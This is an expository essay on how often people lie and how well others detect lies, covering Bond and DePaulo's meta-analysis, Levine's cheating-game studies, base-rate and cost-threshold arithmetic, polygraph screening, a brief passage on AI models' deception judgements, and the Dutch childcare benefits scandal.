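Halevy and colleagues compared self-reports of lying with behaviour. They surveyed 527 students, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Many liars prove honest about their dishonesty* (2013). Serota and Levine write that some of these students later rolled a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and reported the result. They could earn more by breaking the rules. The reported rolls were higher than chance would produce, so some students must have cheated. Students who had admitted to more lies in the survey also tended to report higher rolls, with a correlation of 0.39.

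Students who admitted to lying a lot did tend to behave less honestly, which is good evidence that the survey answers were not just noise. *Self-reported ethical risk taking tendencies predict actual dishonesty* (2014) describes a similar result from a task in which people reported whether their own predictions had come true. Those who admitted to unethical tendencies lied more, but only when lying earned them money.

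However, a correlation cannot show whether people report the right number of lies. If every student in Amsterdam had told twice as many lies as they admitted, the correlation would still have been 0.39. It is also weak enough that some students who claimed never to lie may have cheated. The researchers could not identify them, because an honest student who rolls a six looks the same as a cheat who claims one. Some people may also cheat an experimenter out of a little money but not lie to friends, or the reverse.

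Errors in self-reports could also exaggerate the share of lies told by a few prolific liars. If many people who lie occasionally deny it, lying is more evenly spread than the surveys suggest. Joke answers and careless ones could have the same effect, because a few people report so many of the lies. Daiku and colleagues excluded a student who claimed more than 10,000 lies in a day, and Serota and colleagues excluded an American who claimed 134. Joking is a less likely explanation for the pattern in the 91-day study, because participants would have had to keep it up for three months.

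Self-reports are therefore more reliable for comparing how much people lie than for measuring how much any one person lies. The true averages are probably higher than the reported ones, though nobody knows by how much.

### Why no single figure fits every setting

The base rate of lying would depend on what researchers divided the lies by, even if people counted their lies perfectly. The students in the diary study and the participants in the 91-day study both told about two lies a day. But the students told roughly 31 lies per 100 social interactions, while lies made up 7% of communication in the 91-day study.

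Much of this difference comes from the method of counting. The students recorded only about seven interactions a day, because they left out conversations shorter than ten minutes unless they had lied in them. Serota and colleagues point out that this distorts the rate. A long conversation can also contain one lie among many true statements. Cacuci and colleagues asked 30 Romanians, nearly all women, to describe true and false things they had said over about two weeks. Of the 223 lies they described, 191 came from interactions in which they had also said something true. A researcher who counts each of these conversations as deceptive will get a much higher base rate than one who counts statements.

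The rate also depends on who is listening and what the lie is about. DePaulo and Deborah Kashy found that people told everyday lies to their spouses and children in less than one in ten interactions, according to Scientific American. Serious lies, about things such as affairs, were mostly told to close partners, who were the targets of 53% of those told by community members and 72.7% of those told by students. Someone could therefore be right to trust a partner's everyday remarks and still be most at risk of a serious lie from that partner.

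Incentives can raise the rate much further. Job applicants have an obvious reason to exaggerate or lie, and interviewers often cannot check what they say. Serota and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Levashina and Campion, who estimated that applicants tell lies in 28% to 75% of job interviews. By comparison, only 40% of adults in the American survey reported lying at all over a whole day. The range for interviews is wide partly because flattering self-presentation is hard to distinguish from lying.

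Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012), in *Lies in Disguise*, tested how often people lie when lying earns them money and nobody can catch them. They had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. An honest group would report each number about one time in six, so the researchers could estimate from the totals how many people had lied without knowing which ones. They concluded that about 20% of people who were new to the task lied to the fullest extent possible and that 39% were fully honest. Many of the others cheated, but by less than they could have.

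Dishonesty seems to vary less between countries than people expect. In *Cut From the Same Cloth*, researchers gave a die-rolling task to students and coffee-shop customers in five countries with different levels of corruption. Other people in each country predicted that honesty would differ between countries, but participants in all five showed limited and similar dishonesty. What a speaker stands to gain may therefore be a better clue to whether they are lying than their nationality.

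Unsolicited messages, such as emails from strangers, differ from conversation because one person can send huge numbers of them. Suppose that 1,000 honest people each send ten messages to strangers, while one fraudster sends 10,000. Half the messages are then deceptive, even though 99.9% of the senders are honest. Surveys of how many lies people tell are therefore almost no help in estimating what share of the messages in an inbox are deceptive.

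Insurance fraud is hard to measure because the available records usually cover only the fraud that somebody discovered. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims and proves that 100 are false. Its recorded fraud rate is 1%. If it catches half of all false claims, the true rate is 2%, but if it catches one in ten, the true rate is 10%. The insurer cannot tell from its own records which rate is correct. Small exaggerations are especially likely to go undetected. The news site NoCamels quotes Shalvi's example of someone who claims that a stolen television was a couple of inches larger than it was. The insurer can hardly check the size because the television is gone.

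## How well people tell lies from truths

People who have to decide on the spot whether a stranger is lying do only slightly better than chance. In experiments where half the statements are lies, they are right about 54% of the time. They do better when they know the circumstances, can ask a well-chosen question or have time to check the facts.

### The standard experiment

In the kind of experiment described in the first section, researchers call the people who make true and false statements senders and the people who assess those statements judges. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, reanalysed an unusually large experiment in which 50 people played both roles. Each person answered eight short questions, such as what their favourite holiday destination was or what their parents did for work, four truthfully and four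 falsely. They then made more than 19,000 judgements of one another's answers. They rated answers honest 63% of the time and were right 55% of the time.

Most experiments are much smaller. In a typical study in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, about 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, and a message lasted under a minute. The judges had never met the senders and could not check anything.

Bond and DePaulo combined results from 24,483 judges in 384 separate groups. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Levine, Park and McCornack had named this gap the veracity effect in 1999. Levine credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, then a master's student in Hawaii.

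Most groups scored close to the average. More than three-quarters scored above 50%, and fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The best group reached 73% and the worst 31%, but results far from the average came from experiments with few judgements, where luck has more influence. Changing the conditions made little difference to accuracy.

| Condition | Judgements correct |
|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 50.5% |
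| Sound without picture | 53.0% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% |
| Senders had no time to prepare | 53.2% |
| Senders had time to prepare | 53.7% |
| Senders had no special reason to want to be believed | 53.4% |
| Senders had a special reason | 53.9% |
| Ordinary judges | 53.3% |
| Expert judges, such as police officers and auditors | 54.5% |

These figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too, so Bond and DePaulo also looked at experiments that varied one condition at a time. These confirmed that judges do worse without sound, and judges who saw only the speaker's face did no better than guessing. Unprepared lies were slightly easier to catch. Judges who had already seen the same person speak were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not.

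The small advantage of experts disappeared in 19 studies where experts and other people judged the same messages. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) asked students and police officers to judge true and false confessions by prison inmates. The police were more confident but no more accurate. Kassin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people committed a mock crime and then denied it. Some observers had trained in a method that police use to spot lies, but they still could not reliably tell the guilty from the innocent.

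Critics often object that liars in a laboratory have little to lose, and that serious lies might be easier to spot. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, motivated speakers' lies were somewhat easier to tell from truths. But motivation also made people look less honest whether or not they were lying. Judges who watched without sound believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo suggest that fear of being disbelieved resembles the guilt people expect of a liar. An innocent suspect with a lot to lose may therefore look more dishonest than a friend telling a white lie.

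Levine and colleagues point out that 54% accuracy is reliably better than chance because the result is so consistent. Bond and DePaulo add that the effect is larger than most in social psychology relative to the differences between judges. But this is largely because judges differ so little, and it does not make 54% any more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a stranger.

### Why liars are hard to spot

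Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to see. The first explanation seems plausible. In a survey of people in 58 countries, averted eyes were the most commonly named sign of lying in 51 of them, but liars do not reliably avert their eyes. A 2003 review by DePaulo and others covered 158 possible cues to deception in 120 studies, and most had little or no connection with lying. Liars gave fewer details, told less plausible stories and spoke at a higher pitch, but all these differences were small.

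Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. A judge can't see whether someone is lying, so has to infer it from cues such as hesitation or lack of detail. Accuracy then depends on how well the cues reveal lying, how consistently the judge's verdicts follow the cues, and how closely the cues that sway the judge match the ones that reveal lying. Hartwig and Bond estimated each as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and multiplied them:

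0.36 (cues reveal lying) × 0.63 (verdicts follow cues) × 0.93 (match between the two) = 0.21 (accuracy)

The match of 0.93 suggests that judges mostly respond to the right cues. A perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges also followed the cues with complete consistency, accuracy would reach 0.36, but no higher, because the cues are weak. In studies of other kinds of human judgement, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80.

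Hartwig and Bond could not measure the match directly, so they calculated it from the other three numbers. They assumed that the variation in lying that the measured cues left unexplained was unrelated to the variation in verdicts that those cues left unexplained. If the two are as closely related as is usual in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. That is still close to the average of 0.80 for other kinds of judgement, so relying on the wrong cues is unlikely to be the main problem.

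The surveys gave a different impression because people don't judge others the way they say they do. In the experiments, eye contact correlated only weakly with being judged deceptive (−0.15). Judges were far more suspicious of speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). They also distrusted statements with few details, which is reasonable, but they relied on this clue more heavily (−0.37) than its link to actual lying justified (−0.20). The gap between the cues people name and the cues they use is another problem for Stel and colleagues' argument that distrustful judges go wrong because they follow the mistaken cues they name.

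Some people look more honest than others. Levine calls this honest demeanour and attributes it to a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions that have little to do with whether a person is telling the truth. Most judges will therefore think that a nervous person telling the truth is dishonest and that a relaxed liar is honest.

In the experiment with 50 people, the judges differed little in their ability to tell lies from truths, but some speakers were much easier to read than others. The judges' accuracy had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of only 3 percentage points. Each judge made nearly 400 judgements, so luck alone would produce a spread of about 2.5 points even if all the judges were equally skilled. The rate at which the group judged each speaker correctly had a spread of 8 points, although there were as many judgements per speaker as per judge.

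Judges average 54%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, even though demeanour has so little to do with honesty. Levine explains this by proposing that a few people are transparent liars, who almost always give themselves away. Suppose one liar in eight does so, and judges believe 61% of everyone else, whether or not they are lying. Judges would then catch all the transparent liars and 39% of the other liars, or about 47% of all lies, and would believe 61% of truths. Bond and DePaulo found these same averages. But judges would also get them if every liar showed slight signs of lying, so the averages alone don't prove Levine right.

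### The cheating game

In most of these experiments, the senders lie because a researcher has told them to. They have done nothing wrong and will suffer little if nobody believes them. Levine's team designed a game in which people decide for themselves whether to cheat and whether to lie about it. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes the game.

A student comes to the laboratory for what seems to be a study of teamwork. The student and a partner answer ten trivia questions together, and both win money for each correct answer. The researcher puts a stack of banknotes in front of each of them and removes one for each wrong answer. The questions, such as who discovered X-rays, are hard, so the stacks shrink quickly. Partway through, the researcher takes a phone call and leaves the room for an emergency, leaving the answers in a folder within easy reach.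 The partner, who secretly works for the researchers, suggests looking at them but backs off if the student objects.

After the game, an interviewer questions the student on camera, usually asking whether anyone cheated. The researchers already know the answer from the partner. Because a university can punish cheating, as Levine notes in *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection*, students have good reason to want the interviewer to believe them, whether or not they cheated.

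In the 126 interviews from the first section, a judge would hear 96 true denials of cheating, 18 false denials and 12 true confessions. A judge who believed everyone would be right in 108 of them, or 86%. One who believed the confessions but doubted every denial would be right in only 30, or 24%.

Interviewers can greatly change how many cheaters confess. *The impact of accusatory, non-accusatory, bait, and false evidence questioning on deception detection* (Levine, Shulman and colleagues, 2013) found that 80% of cheaters confessed when the interviewer falsely claimed to have evidence against them, compared with 20% when the interviewer made no accusation. No innocent student confessed. Judges were right 72% of the time overall and 70% of the time when confessions were excluded. After the researchers also adjusted for how many of the students were honest, the figure fell to 62%. A good part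 of the high score therefore came from judging a group in which most people told the truth, though 62% is still better than the usual 54%.

Levine later pooled data on 485 people from several versions of the game and again found that true confessions were common and false ones were not. Other researchers have persuaded innocent people to confess in experiments. Levine suggests that those participants may have had different goals or motives, or may have responded to what they thought the experimenter wanted.

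The game also let researchers study how people judge confessions and denials. In 2010, Levine, Kim and Blair proposed a projected motive model, in which judges imagine why a person would make a statement if it were false. A cheater has an obvious reason to deny cheating, but an innocent person has no obvious reason to confess. The model predicts that judges will believe confessions more readily than denials, whether or not the statements are true.

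Judging by motive works well for the confessions in the cheating game, because almost all of them are true. It works badly for false confessions, because their motives, such as wanting an interrogation to end, are harder to imagine. It also helps little with denials, because a cheater and an innocent student both want the interviewer to believe them. Readers of the assault statement in Schemmel and colleagues' experiment had a similar difficulty. The promotion gave the woman a possible reason to lie, but she would have had the same disagreement with her colleague if the accusation were true.

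### Better questions and more context

A single question can make liars much easier to spot. In one comparison, interviewers asked students whether anyone had cheated, then followed up with one of two questions. When they asked "Why should I believe you?", people who watched the interviews were right half the time or less. When they asked what the student's partner would say if questioned, viewers were right 70% of the time. Honest students knew what their partner would say, but cheaters had to guess whether theirs had confessed. "Why should I believe you?" put honest students at a disadvantage because it surprised them and they struggled to answer.

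Asking about the partner worked because honest students and cheaters knew different things. The style of questioning made little difference to accuracy in the 2013 study, but that study compared ways of putting pressure on people, such as accusing them or bluffing about evidence. The difference between these two kinds of questioning also explains why merely hearing somebody answer questions makes listeners more trusting but no more accurate.

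Interviewers can't always use such questions, though. In the game, everyone has a partner who saw what happened, and the interviewer can credibly promise to speak to that partner. A question about a third person would be much less useful against a liar who acted alone.

Context can also help a listener detect a lie from what the speaker says. Blair, Levine and Shaw tested this with the game's recordings in 2010 and concluded that considering what people say in context improves accuracy. Suppose a student explains a correct answer by saying that everybody knows who discovered X-rays. A judge who has never seen the questions may find this reasonable, but one who knows that most teams miss most of the questions has a reason to doubt it, even if the student's manner is the same.

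Paying more attention to manner can even make people worse at telling lies from truths. Levine's team showed some people an episode of *Lie to Me*, a television drama about a psychologist who solves crimes by reading body language. Others watched a different crime drama or nothing. The *Lie to Me* viewers were no better at catching liars in the recorded interviews, and they doubted more of the honest students. Companies sell online lessons in reading such signals (Levine, 2018).

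### How lies come to light

Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to decide immediately whether someone is lying. In 2002, Park and colleagues asked people to describe a time when they had discovered a lie. Most said they had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Discovery often took days, weeks or months, and very few people had caught the liar from behavior alone.

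Masip and Herrero (2015) found a similar contrast among police officers. When asked how to detect lies, the officers tended to mention behaviour, but when they described lies they had actually uncovered, they relied more on information from outside the conversation. This helps explain how experienced officers can remain confident in reading behaviour, since they do catch liars, though often by other means.

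Such surveys cannot show how many lies go undiscovered, because people can only describe the lies they know about. People also probably remember serious lies better than trivial ones. Someone might see from a friend's face that the friend is lying about liking their muffins and forget it by the evening, but they are unlikely to forget discovering an affair through a hotel receipt. The surveys are therefore good evidence of how important lies come to light, but weaker evidence of how people notice small ones.

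Most experiments seem to leave out the evidence people use in daily life, a limitation Bond and DePaulo acknowledge. Judges in the laboratory cannot phone a witness, look up a record or wait to see whether the story changes. A person who does badly there might still discover many lies eventually, although by then the liar may have got what they wanted.

### How the mixture of truths and lies changes accuracy

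Hee Sun Park and Levine's rule for calculating accuracy, which the first section introduced, follows from counting correct judgements. Suppose that a judge hears 1,000 messages, of which a share *h* is honest. There are then 1,000 × *h* truths and 1,000 × (1 − *h*) lies. If the judge recognizes a share *T* of the truths and a share *L* of the lies, the number of correct judgements is 1,000 × *h* × *T* plus 1,000 × (1 − *h*) × *L*. Dividing by 1,000 gives the overall accuracy:

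accuracy = *T* × *h* + *L* × (1 − *h*) = *L* + (*T* − *L*) × *h*

The second form shows that accuracy changes in a straight line with the share of honest messages, from *L* when every message is a lie to *T* when every message is true. For the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, *T* is 0.61 and *L* is 0.47, so accuracy is 0.47 + 0.14 × *h*.

| Share of messages that are lies | Average judge is right | Someone who believes everything is right |
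|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 7% | 60% | 93% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% |

When half the messages are lies, the average judge does slightly better than someone who believes everything. When only 7% are lies, the judge is right about 60% of the time and the believer 93%. The judge beats both the believer and someone who doubts everything only when lies make up between about 46% and 53% of the messages. Outside that range, people who judge as they do in the laboratory would be right more often if they gave the same answer every time. But the believer never catches a lie, so the better strategy also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

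The veracity effect comes directly from truth bias. Judges who hear equal numbers of truths and lies believe about 57% of the messages. If they believed exactly half, they would recognize truths and lies equally often. Each percentage point of belief above 50% widens the gap between the two recognition rates by 2 points, so a 7-point bias produces the 14-point gap that Bond and DePaulo found. People who lean towards doubt recognize lies more often than truths, so their accuracy should fall as the share of honest speakers rises. According to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015), police officers and prisoners have leaned towards doubt in some studies.

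Park and Levine's formula is arithmetic, but using it to predict accuracy assumes that changing the mix of truths and lies doesn't change the share of each that judges recognize. Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes tested this in 2006 by varying the mix, and found that accuracy changed in a predictable straight line. In 2014, Levine, Clare and others extended the research to interactive settings, where judges do more than watch a recording.

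A straight line means that people judged in much the same way even when the proportion of liars changed. That makes sense if they did not know the proportion and could not learn it. Participants in Street's experiment, by contrast, heard whether most players had probably lied, and they adjusted how many they believed. Bond and DePaulo expect people outside the laboratory to adjust similarly, because they have some idea of where lies are common, and expect liars to respond by choosing settings where people are trusting. The formula will therefore be least reliable where listeners know a setting well or liars can choose their victims.

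An AI model in one study did badly at judging a realistic mixture of lies and truths. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could judge whether people were lying in 12 experiments, some of which used recordings of the cheating interviews. When people talked about their feelings towards friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements honest and was right 57.7% of the time. But it judged that more than three-quarters of the students in the cheating interviews had cheated and were lying about it.

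Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes an experiment in which an AI model recognized 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. By Park and Levine's formula, the model would be right about 53% of the time if half the speakers were lying, but only 24% of the time if 7% were. Markowitz and Levine found even lower accuracy, 15.9%, when they used a realistic mixture of honest and dishonest speakers in interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time.

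Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, so its results are weak evidence about newer ones. AI models also don't always lean towards suspicion. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that the models tested were more inclined than people to believe statements, although models designed to reason step by step were less inclined than the others.

### What a 50-50 experiment can show

People in these studies usually judge equal numbers of truths and lies, as did 343 of the 384 groups in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), Levine's reanalysis of their data, is about truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of using equal numbers.

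When judges hear equal numbers of truths and lies, they can't score above 50% just by believing or doubting everyone, so their scores show whether they can tell truths from lies at all. Equal numbers are also practical. If only 7% of the messages were lies, each judge would have to hear almost 230 messages to hear 16 lies.

These experiments are good evidence that people can tell little from a stranger's behaviour about whether the stranger is lying, that experts do no better, and that asking a better question can help. They do not show how often people are right in ordinary life, because that depends on how many of the people they meet are lying and what else they know.

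Changing the mixture to 7% lies would not by itself solve the problem. The judges would still know they were in an experiment about lying, so they would probably believe fewer truths and fewer lies than people do in daily life. Outside the laboratory, some people also lie far more than others, and a hearer may know a speaker's reputation. Experiments usually remove this clue because the researchers decide who will lie.

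The 54% figure can be misleading. Suppose a more trusting hearer believes 98% of the truths they hear and 90% of the lies. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, this person would be right 54% of the time, the same as the average judge. If 7% of messages were lies, they would be right about 92% of the time but would still believe nine lies out of ten.

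## What it costs to disbelieve an honest person

Where most people are honest, most suspicions of lying are wrong. Suppose the average judge from Bond and DePaulo's experiments hears 1,000 statements, of which 70 are lies. The judge catches 47% of the lies, about 33, and wrongly doubts 39% of the 930 truths, about 363. Of the 396 statements the judge doubts, only 33, or about 8%, are lies.

The chance of a lie was already 7% before the judge heard the statement, so the judge's suspicion adds little more than one percentage point. The judge's trust is no more informative, since 37 of the other 604 statements, all of which the judge believes, are lies, or 6%.

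### How often a suspicion is right

This calculation is Bayes' rule done with counts. As before, let *h* be the share of honest statements, *T* the share of truths that the judge recognizes and *L* the share of lies. Then:

probability that a doubted statement is a lie = *L* × (1 − *h*) / (*L* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *T*) × *h*)

The top line counts the lies the judge doubts, and the bottom line counts everything the judge doubts. When lies are rare, even a modest share of the truths outnumbers all the lies. The table compares the average judge with a better one, who is right about 70% of both truths and lies. That is about as well as people did in the cheating interviews when the interviewer asked what the student's partner would say.

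| Share of statements that are lies | Average judge's doubts that are right | Better judge's doubts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 7% | 8% | 15% |
| 30% | 34% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% |

Someone who catches 70% of liars can still be wrong about most of the people they suspect. If they also wrongly suspect 30% of honest people, and half the statements they judge are lies, 70% of the people they suspect are liars. If only 7% of the statements are lies, 85% of the people they suspect are honest.

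### When doubt is worth the risk

Whether an 8% chance of a lie justifies doubt depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *B* be the cost of believing a lie, *D* the cost of doubting a truth, and *p* the probability that the statement is a lie. Believing it costs *p* × *B* on average, and doubting it costs (1 − *p*) × *D*. Doubt is cheaper when:

(1 − *p*) × *D* < *p* × *B*, which rearranges to *p* > *D* / (*B* + *D*)

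Suppose a woman at a railway station says that someone stole her purse and that she needs £20 to get home. If she is lying, whoever helps her loses £20, so *B* is 20. If she is honest and nobody helps, she spends the night at the station, which we might value at 50. The threshold is 50/70, or 71%. A passer-by who thinks there is a 60% chance that she is lying should still give her the money.

Suppose an acquaintance asks to borrow £100 and promises to repay it next month. A lender who believes a false promise loses £100. A lender who refuses an honest borrower who can easily get the money elsewhere loses goodwill worth perhaps £5. The lender should therefore refuse if the chance that the promise is false is above 5/105, or about 5%, which means refusing even some promises that are very likely to be honest.

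If 7% of such requests are dishonest, the average judge's impression of the speaker doesn't change either decision. The chance of a lie is 8% if the speaker seems dishonest and 6% if not. Both figures are above the 5% threshold for one decision and far below the 71% threshold for the other. An impression this weak matters only when believing a lie is between about 11 and 15 times as harmful as doubting a truth. To justify refusing the woman at the station, the passer-by would need evidence about 33 times as likely to come from a liar as from an honest person. Liars are only about 1.2 times as likely as honest people to seem dishonest to judges.

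The formula assumes that correct judgements cause no loss, that the hearer cares only about average results, and that the hearer cannot check before deciding whether to believe. It also assumes that the share of liars stays the same however hearers behave, but if everyone at the station gave £20 on request, more people would falsely claim to have lost their purses.

The choice of whose costs to include in the formula matters most. The passer-by loses the £20, but the woman bears the cost of a wrong refusal. A passer-by who counted only their own losses would set *D*, and therefore the threshold, close to zero and would never help anyone.

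### Searching for a few spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. Some US agencies use it to screen employees they have no particular reason to suspect. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the difficulty of such screening with 10,000 imaginary employees, 10 of whom are spies. Examiners can set the test strictly enough to catch most spies or leniently enough to clear most loyal staff.

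| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

These figures are based on a generous accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The council thought polygraphs would do worse in practice, partly because spies have good reason to learn how to beat them.

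The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but passing everybody would be right 99.9% of the time. The same imaginary test looks much better on criminal suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the setting. The National Research Council found that the share of guilty people among those tested (the base rate) affects the number of false accusations per culprit far more than the test's accuracy or setting does.

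By the threshold formula, dismissing everyone who failed the strict test would make sense only if keeping a spy did about 200 times as much harm as losing a loyal employee. A spy might well do that much harm, but the agency would lose 16% of its loyal staff, including some it needs to protect the country, and the two remaining spies would have passed the test. The council also warned that testing could lower morale and deter good applicants. It advised agencies that insist on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often do this with imperfect medical tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, and none exists for spies.

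A better argument for screening is that it may deter people from spying or frighten them into confessing. The council thought this likely, even with a lenient setting, but the effect depends on people believing the test works, whether or not it does.

Private employers in the United States once used polygraphs widely. According to Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002), Senate testimony held that 400,000 workers suffered each year from wrongly failing them. Congress then banned most such tests but exempted government agencies.

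### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Until 2011 its computer system was so poor that officials could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Ministers promised to be tougher on fraud, and the tax office set up a team to look for people who organized it.

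The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) presents a parliamentary committee's findings on what followed. When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they stopped the allowances of every parent who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of the families. Senior officials knew this as the "80% wrong/20% correct" approach and noted that they should discuss the honest 20% with politicians. The committee found no evidence that they ever did, and no quantitative basis for the figures. Officials took the same approach to parents at an agency where investigators had found no evidence of fraud.

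So officials acted on a base rate nobody had measured. Even if that rate had been correct, stopping everyone's allowance would have been wrong if losing it harmed an honest family more than four times as much as paying a dishonest one harmed the state, because the threshold would then have been above 80%.

If officials found one mistake, such as a missing signature, they could reclaim the whole year's allowance, which the parents had already spent on childcare. Parents whom officials judged malicious or grossly negligent had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments. Officials cited malice or gross negligence to reject about two-thirds of requests for easier terms, often because a parent had been late to report that the childcare had ended. Parents who could not pay risked losing their cars and homes.

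The law did not require officials to reclaim the full amount. In 2009 the state's lawyer told the tax office that it could reduce an allowance in proportion to the problem, though he considered full recovery "arguable". The tax office chose full recovery, and the highest administrative court allowed it until October 2019.

A later inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the rules had erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes. It also blamed financial incentives. The tax office had received €25 million for extra checks, but had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. It therefore gained when it reclaimed money, while parents paid for its mistakes. Like the passer-by who counts only their own £20, the office had a reason to treat *D* as almost zero.

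The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The government resigned in January 2021. The budget for putting things right is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The harm also reached people who had never claimed anything. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a November 2026 ruling that the state is liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

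The compensation scheme seems to have made the opposite mistake. At least 20,000 parents who were not victims received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) puts the payments at €30,000 or more each, or at least €600 million in total. Real victims had to wait longer for help as a result, so believing false claims can also harm honest people, especially when they are in the same queue.

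### Why the best amount of fraud is not zero

Patrick McKenzie argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that a sensible business tolerates some fraud. Criminals steal roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year with stolen card details, and shops absorb most of the loss. A shop could avoid this loss by meeting every customer before selling to them, but it would make very few sales. Even adding a box to a checkout form loses some honest customers. A shop should therefore tighten its checks only as long as doing so saves more in fraud than it loses in sales, which usually means stopping before fraud reaches zero.

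The threshold formula shows why some shops should tolerate much more fraud than others. Suppose a customer offers £100 for software that costs the seller £10 to supply. Turning away an honest customer loses £90 of profit, while serving a thief, whose payment the bank will later reverse, loses £10. The seller should refuse only if the chance of fraud is above 90%. For a £100 games console that costs the shop £90, turning away an honest customer loses £10 and serving a thief loses £90, so the threshold is 10%. McKenzie observes that, in practice, sellers of software and streaming accept much more fraud than sellers of expensive hardware.

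McKenzie argues that a society should also accept some cheating in benefits and taxes. The comparison is imperfect, because a shop loses money from both kinds of mistake and so has a reason to balance them. When a benefits office refuses an honest claimant, the harm falls on the claimant, who can't go to a competitor. McKenzie recognizes a similar problem with identity theft, where companies can take risks that fall on other people, and suggests that regulation could help.

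The present amount of fraud may be far too high, even if the best amount is above zero. The introduction to *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*, a Complex Systems podcast episode with an economist who studies fraud against the US government, suggests that fairly routine work could save tens of billions of dollars.

McKenzie, in *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, argues for stronger controls using an example from Minnesota. State investigators there believed, though they had not measured the rate, that more than half of all reimbursements to daycare centres over several years were fraudulent. They had filmed centres with no children in them that were billing for children by name. Other officials refused to estimate the amount of fraud, saying they could count only cases that had ended in a conviction. But if the investigators were even roughly right, someone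 who believed every centre would be wrong about as often as right.

McKenzie mainly objects to governments paying first and investigating later. Minnesota accepted handwritten sign-in sheets as proof of attendance, although one teenager sometimes signed for dozens of parents. The state had to watch buildings for weeks to disprove them. McKenzie would rather ask for evidence that is easy for honest businesses to produce and hard for dishonest ones, such as a quick phone video of the workplace. In a study of ambulance rides to dialysis funded by the US Medicare programme, prosecutions reduced fraud by about 20%, while requiring approval in advance reduced it by 68%. The researchers tried to separate fraudulent rides from legitimate ones, which matters because paperwork can also deter patients who need the rides.

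The Dutch system also paid first and investigated later. According to the 2020 inquiry, late checks created opportunities for fraudsters and left honest parents uncertain about what they might have to repay. A quick check before the first payment would have caught many mistakes before they cost anyone a year's allowance. It would also have made each false positive much less harmful, because sending in a missing signature is a far smaller burden than selling a home. The 2024 inquiry recommended combating genuine fraud while being "wary of excesses".

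### Insult, lost cooperation and injustice

Doubting an honest person can do harm even when no money is at stake. If the match in the first section had replied that the visiting sister was obviously made up, the sender could reasonably have felt insulted and might not have suggested another evening. People who expect to be doubted may also stop offering information, asking for help or applying for jobs. The hurt can last even after someone has cleared their name. A benefits claimant told the 2024 Dutch inquiry that, even after winning a court case, they still felt too ashamed to tell most people what had happened. These losses are easy to leave out of *D* because they are hard to measure and the hearer may never see them.

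The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of Fricker's main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury refuses to believe a Black defendant who is telling the truth. The jury convicts an innocent man, and Fricker argues that it also wrongs him by refusing to treat him as someone who knows what happened and can tell others.

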